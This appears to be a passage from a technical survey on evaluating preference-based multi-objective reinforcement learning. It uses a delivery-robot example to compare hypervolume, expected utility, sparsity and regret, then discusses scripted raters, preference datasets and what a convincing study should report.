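With two raters, hypervolume is the area of the outcomes that at least one policy in a set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. If the reference point is (0, 0) and each route is measured by the raters' utilities, route A, at (8, 2), covers a rectangle of area 16, and so does route B, at (2, 8). The rectangles overlap in a square of area 4, so the hypervolume is 28.

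To compute expected utility, let w be the weight on rater 1, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A scores 2 + 6w and B scores 8 − 6w. Choosing the better of A and B at each w gives a score between 5 and 8, with an average of 6.5.

*Sparsity* measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. For each rater, the developer sorts the policies by that rater's utility and squares the gaps between neighbours, then adds up the squares for all raters and divides by one less than the number of policies. A lower value means more even coverage.

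| Policies available | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 28 | 6.5 | 72 |
| A, B and D | 32 | 6.5 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 44 | 6.67 | 20 |
| C alone | 36 | 6 | undefined |

Adding D increases the hypervolume because neither A nor B gives both raters at least 4. It doesn't increase expected utility, because D scores 4 under every weight and the better of A and B always scores at least 5. The right measure for judging D depends on who will choose. D could still be the best of the three for a planner who cares about the worse-off rater on each delivery and can't alternate between A and B.

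Expected utility also depends on which weights people are likely to want. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes that all weights are equally likely. If the planner considered only weights between 0.4 and 0.6, adding C to A and B would raise expected utility from 5.3 to 6, a much larger gain than in the table.

Sparsity is the same whether the third route is C or D, although C is better for both raters. A set of almost identical policies would have a sparsity near zero, which looks excellent. Adikari and colleagues therefore recommend reading sparsity together with hypervolume.

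The choice of reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume:

| Reference point | A and B | C alone |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 16 |
| (0, 0) | 28 | 36 |
| (−10, −10) | 288 | 256 |

A distant reference point favours extreme routes such as A, because it gives more credit for rater 1's high utility and reduces the penalty for rater 2's low one. Utilities learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer could look at the results and then choose a reference point that makes a favoured method win. It is better to fix the point in advance at something meaningful, such as the service each rater gets from the existing couriers.

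The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. With the reference point at (−3, −3), A and B together have a hypervolume of 85, and C has 81. If rater 2's utilities were four times as large and the reference point stayed the same, A and B would have 241, and C would rank higher with 243. Rescaling the reference point along with the utilities prevents this reversal, but it doesn't make hypervolumes comparable between tasks.

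A large hypervolume doesn't prove that the agent can do the task. On the drawer task that Adikari and colleagues used, the fairness method, FPbRL, never succeeded at closing the drawer, yet its single policy had a mean hypervolume of 2.9 million, compared with 2.4 million for LEMUR's six policies. That difference means little because the results varied so much between runs.

### Measuring what each rater gets

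A developer should also report each rater's utility from the policy that will serve them, and the utility of the worst-off rater. *Regret* is the difference between a rater's utility from that policy and their utility from a policy trained for them alone. The policy trained for rater 1 alone takes route A, and the one for rater 2 takes route B.

| What the city deploys | Utility for raters 1, 2 | Worst-off rater | Regret for raters 1, 2 |
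|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 8, 2 | 2 | 0, 6 |
| C for everyone | 6, 6 | 6 | 2, 2 |
| D for everyone | 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 4 |
| A for rater 1, B for rater 2 | 8, 8 | 8 | 0, 0 |

Policies A and B leave neither rater with any regret if each has a robot, but they leave one rater with a regret of 6 if the two must share. A study should state which case it measures.

Adding a constant to all of a rater's utilities doesn't change regret, but rescaling them does. In one experiment, Adikari and colleagues use a score that neither change affects, with a random policy at 0 and an oracle at 1. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, instead divides the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. This ratio is simpler, but adding a constant changes it. Route C earns 6 / 8, or 75%, of rater 1's best utility, but adding 10 to every utility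 makes it 16 / 18, or 89%.

Regret is also less informative when the policy used for comparison is poor, as it can be when trained on one rater's reward alone. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, argue that accurate personal rewards aren't enough, because some people's rewards are harder to optimise than others'. Suppose one reward gives the delivery robot 6 points when it arrives and another spreads the same 6 points along the way. Both rank completed routes identically, but the second gives the agent feedback much earlier.

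CurriPO uses policies trained for some people as starting points for others. It saves each policy it trains and tests all the saved policies in short runs against each person's learned reward. It then picks the person whom the saved policies serve worst, leaving out anyone for whom no saved policy reaches a minimum standard. Training continues from the saved policy that suits that person best. At the end, each person gets the saved policy that scores highest on their learned reward.

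In one test, 12 scripted users wanted a simulated cheetah to run at different speeds. Policies trained separately for each user reached an average satisfaction of 0.34, while CurriPO reached 0.51. Average regret measured against the separate policies would therefore have been negative, so it is safer to compare against the best policy that any method has found for each rater.

CurriPO's way of assigning policies is also a good model for testing because it uses only the learned rewards, leaving the true utilities to measure how satisfied each user is. LEMUR's evaluation instead used the true utilities to pick each rater's best recent run from the whole set of policies. A real customer can't choose that way, and taking the best of several noisy runs inflates the scores of a method with many policies. If six identical policies averaged a utility of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the best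 of six runs, one from each policy, would average about 8.5. Picking the policy on one set of runs and scoring it on new ones avoids this inflation.

### What scripted raters can and can't test

Most of these measures require the raters' true utilities, which nobody knows for real people. Researchers can instead use scripted raters, whose answers come from a known reward. Scripted raters also answer instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment with many random seeds and give every method the same raters.

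Early experiments mostly used scripted raters who never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and designed one with adjustable flaws. Given two segments, it follows these steps:

1. If both segments earn less than a set threshold, skip the question.
2. If their rewards differ by less than another threshold, call them equal.
3. Otherwise, choose between them using the Bradley-Terry model, with a reliability setting β and a discount that gives later steps more weight.
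4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

The discount represents a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. With the paper's setting of 0.9 and a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. A robot that drove badly at first and carefully at the end would get a generous rating.

Lee and colleagues tested one rater flaw at a time on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers often seriously hurt performance, whether they came from a 10% error rate or from Bradley-Terry randomness. Skipped questions and ties did not, and on the hardest walking task, allowing them worked better than forcing a perfect rater to choose every time.

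The scripted rater's flaws leave out several things that people do. People can share a mistake, and unlike random mistakes, shared ones don't average out as more people answer. For example, if near misses are hard to see on video, every rater will underrate the danger. The script also doesn't simulate raters getting tired, changing their minds or misunderstanding the question. It skips a question when both clips are poor, but not when one is faster and the other safer, so it can't test methods that learn from incomparable clips.

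In multi-objective experiments, the scripted raters' utility is usually a weighted sum of the task's own reward components. If the method makes the same assumption, the experiment can't show what happens when the assumption is wrong.

Real people may not know their own weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which people first stated how much seven qualities of a chatbot response mattered to them and then rated actual responses. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to responses from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not to responses that scored higher on measures of it calculated from the text. Their written comments were a better guide to their ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. A scripted rater with the profile (0.8, 0.2), by contrast,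 chooses by the weights it reports.

Researchers can also ask real people to follow assigned priorities. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), researchers told participants that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Participants watched three examples of good behaviour and then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Because the researchers knew the intended reward, they could measure how well the system recovered it from human answers. Those answers reflect real lapses of attention and misjudged clips, but not disagreement about what the robot should do.

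### Environments without people and datasets without robots

Several collections of control tasks come with vector rewards. MO-Gymnasium divides the rewards of standard simulations into components, and Kim and Choi based their tasks on it. LEMUR's lander, hopper and cheetah come from a related benchmark, MORL-Generalization. B-Pref provides flawed raters, but each of its tasks has a single reward. Meta-World's robot-arm tasks also have a single reward, so Adikari and colleagues added a penalty for effort to create a conflict.

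These tasks are small compared with the problems that motivate the research. Vamplew and colleagues note that most work considers two to four objectives, whereas a well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten. If each component represented a stakeholder, there could be thousands. The tasks also don't show how real people would weigh a hopper's speed against its jump height, so researchers make up the profiles.

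Datasets of chatbot conversations, by contrast, have many real people but no true rewards. PRISM is the best-known one that keeps rater identities. According to Chua and colleagues, it covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. It also records demographic details and how important each person considers different qualities, which Vamplew and colleagues suggest using to build personal utility functions. Chen's results are a reason to check those functions against the person's ratings before using them. PRISM is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers.

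Chen found stable differences in how PRISM participants weighted features such as length, but estimates of an individual's weights were poor because the median participant had only six conversations. PRISM's structure also complicates testing, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains. Participants write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same responses. After the first turn, all the responses come from the model the participant preferred, so each person's early choices determine what they compare later. Conversations tend to stay on one topic, so holding out whole conversations, rather than random comparisons, stops a model from doing well just because it has already seen the person's views on that topic.

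The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), fills some of these gaps. It has a median of 26 conversations per person, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement directly instead of inferring it from a model. Participants also explained individual comparisons, which could help separate mistakes from differences in values.

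Some developers collect individual answers but publish only averages. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, originally gave the mean score from five raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes a later version that includes each rater's scores. Scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same mean as five scores of 3, but only the first set shows that the raters disagreed.

Test data must identify the raters, even for methods that train on anonymous answers, because otherwise nobody can check whether a method serves each person. VPL also needs rater identities during training, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes. Methods that fit one reward per group need identities in the test data too, because a good group average can hide someone who was put in the wrong group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026)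 fits rewards to groups because its users give too few answers, and too inconsistent ones, for stable personal rewards.

### A minimum for a convincing study

The gaps in these tests and datasets suggest that a convincing study would report at least:

- each rater's prediction accuracy on held-out answers, alongside the accuracy of one shared reward and the rater's agreement with their own repeated answers
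- the same results for people who supplied no training data, with the number of answers used to adapt to them
- every policy's utility for every rater in each run, so that readers can recalculate hypervolume and expected utility with other reference points and weights
- each rater's utility and regret under a stated rule for sharing or assigning policies, with policies chosen without access to the true rewards and scored on new runs
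- a comparison agent that averages the raters' rewards but has the same number of policies, shared memory and training time as the proposed method

Publishing the individual runs would also expose errors. Adikari and colleagues list FPbRL's hypervolume on the hopper as 72,000, with a standard deviation of 4.6 million. Hypervolume can't be negative, and five nonnegative numbers with such a small mean can't vary that much, so at least one figure is wrong. Readers can't correct the error without the original values.

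The study would also need independent people with their own priorities. On the cheetah, 260 answers from scripted raters were enough for LEMUR. If thirty participants each gave that many, it would take about 20 hours in total, plus some time for repeated questions. Real answers may be noisier, so participants might need to give more.

Afterwards, each participant could watch several runs of the policy chosen for them and several of a policy from a pooled reward, without knowing which was which. If at least 21 of the 30 preferred their own, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing each participant's policy with one chosen for someone with different priorities would then show whether the system had learned what each person wanted or had just produced better policies for everyone.
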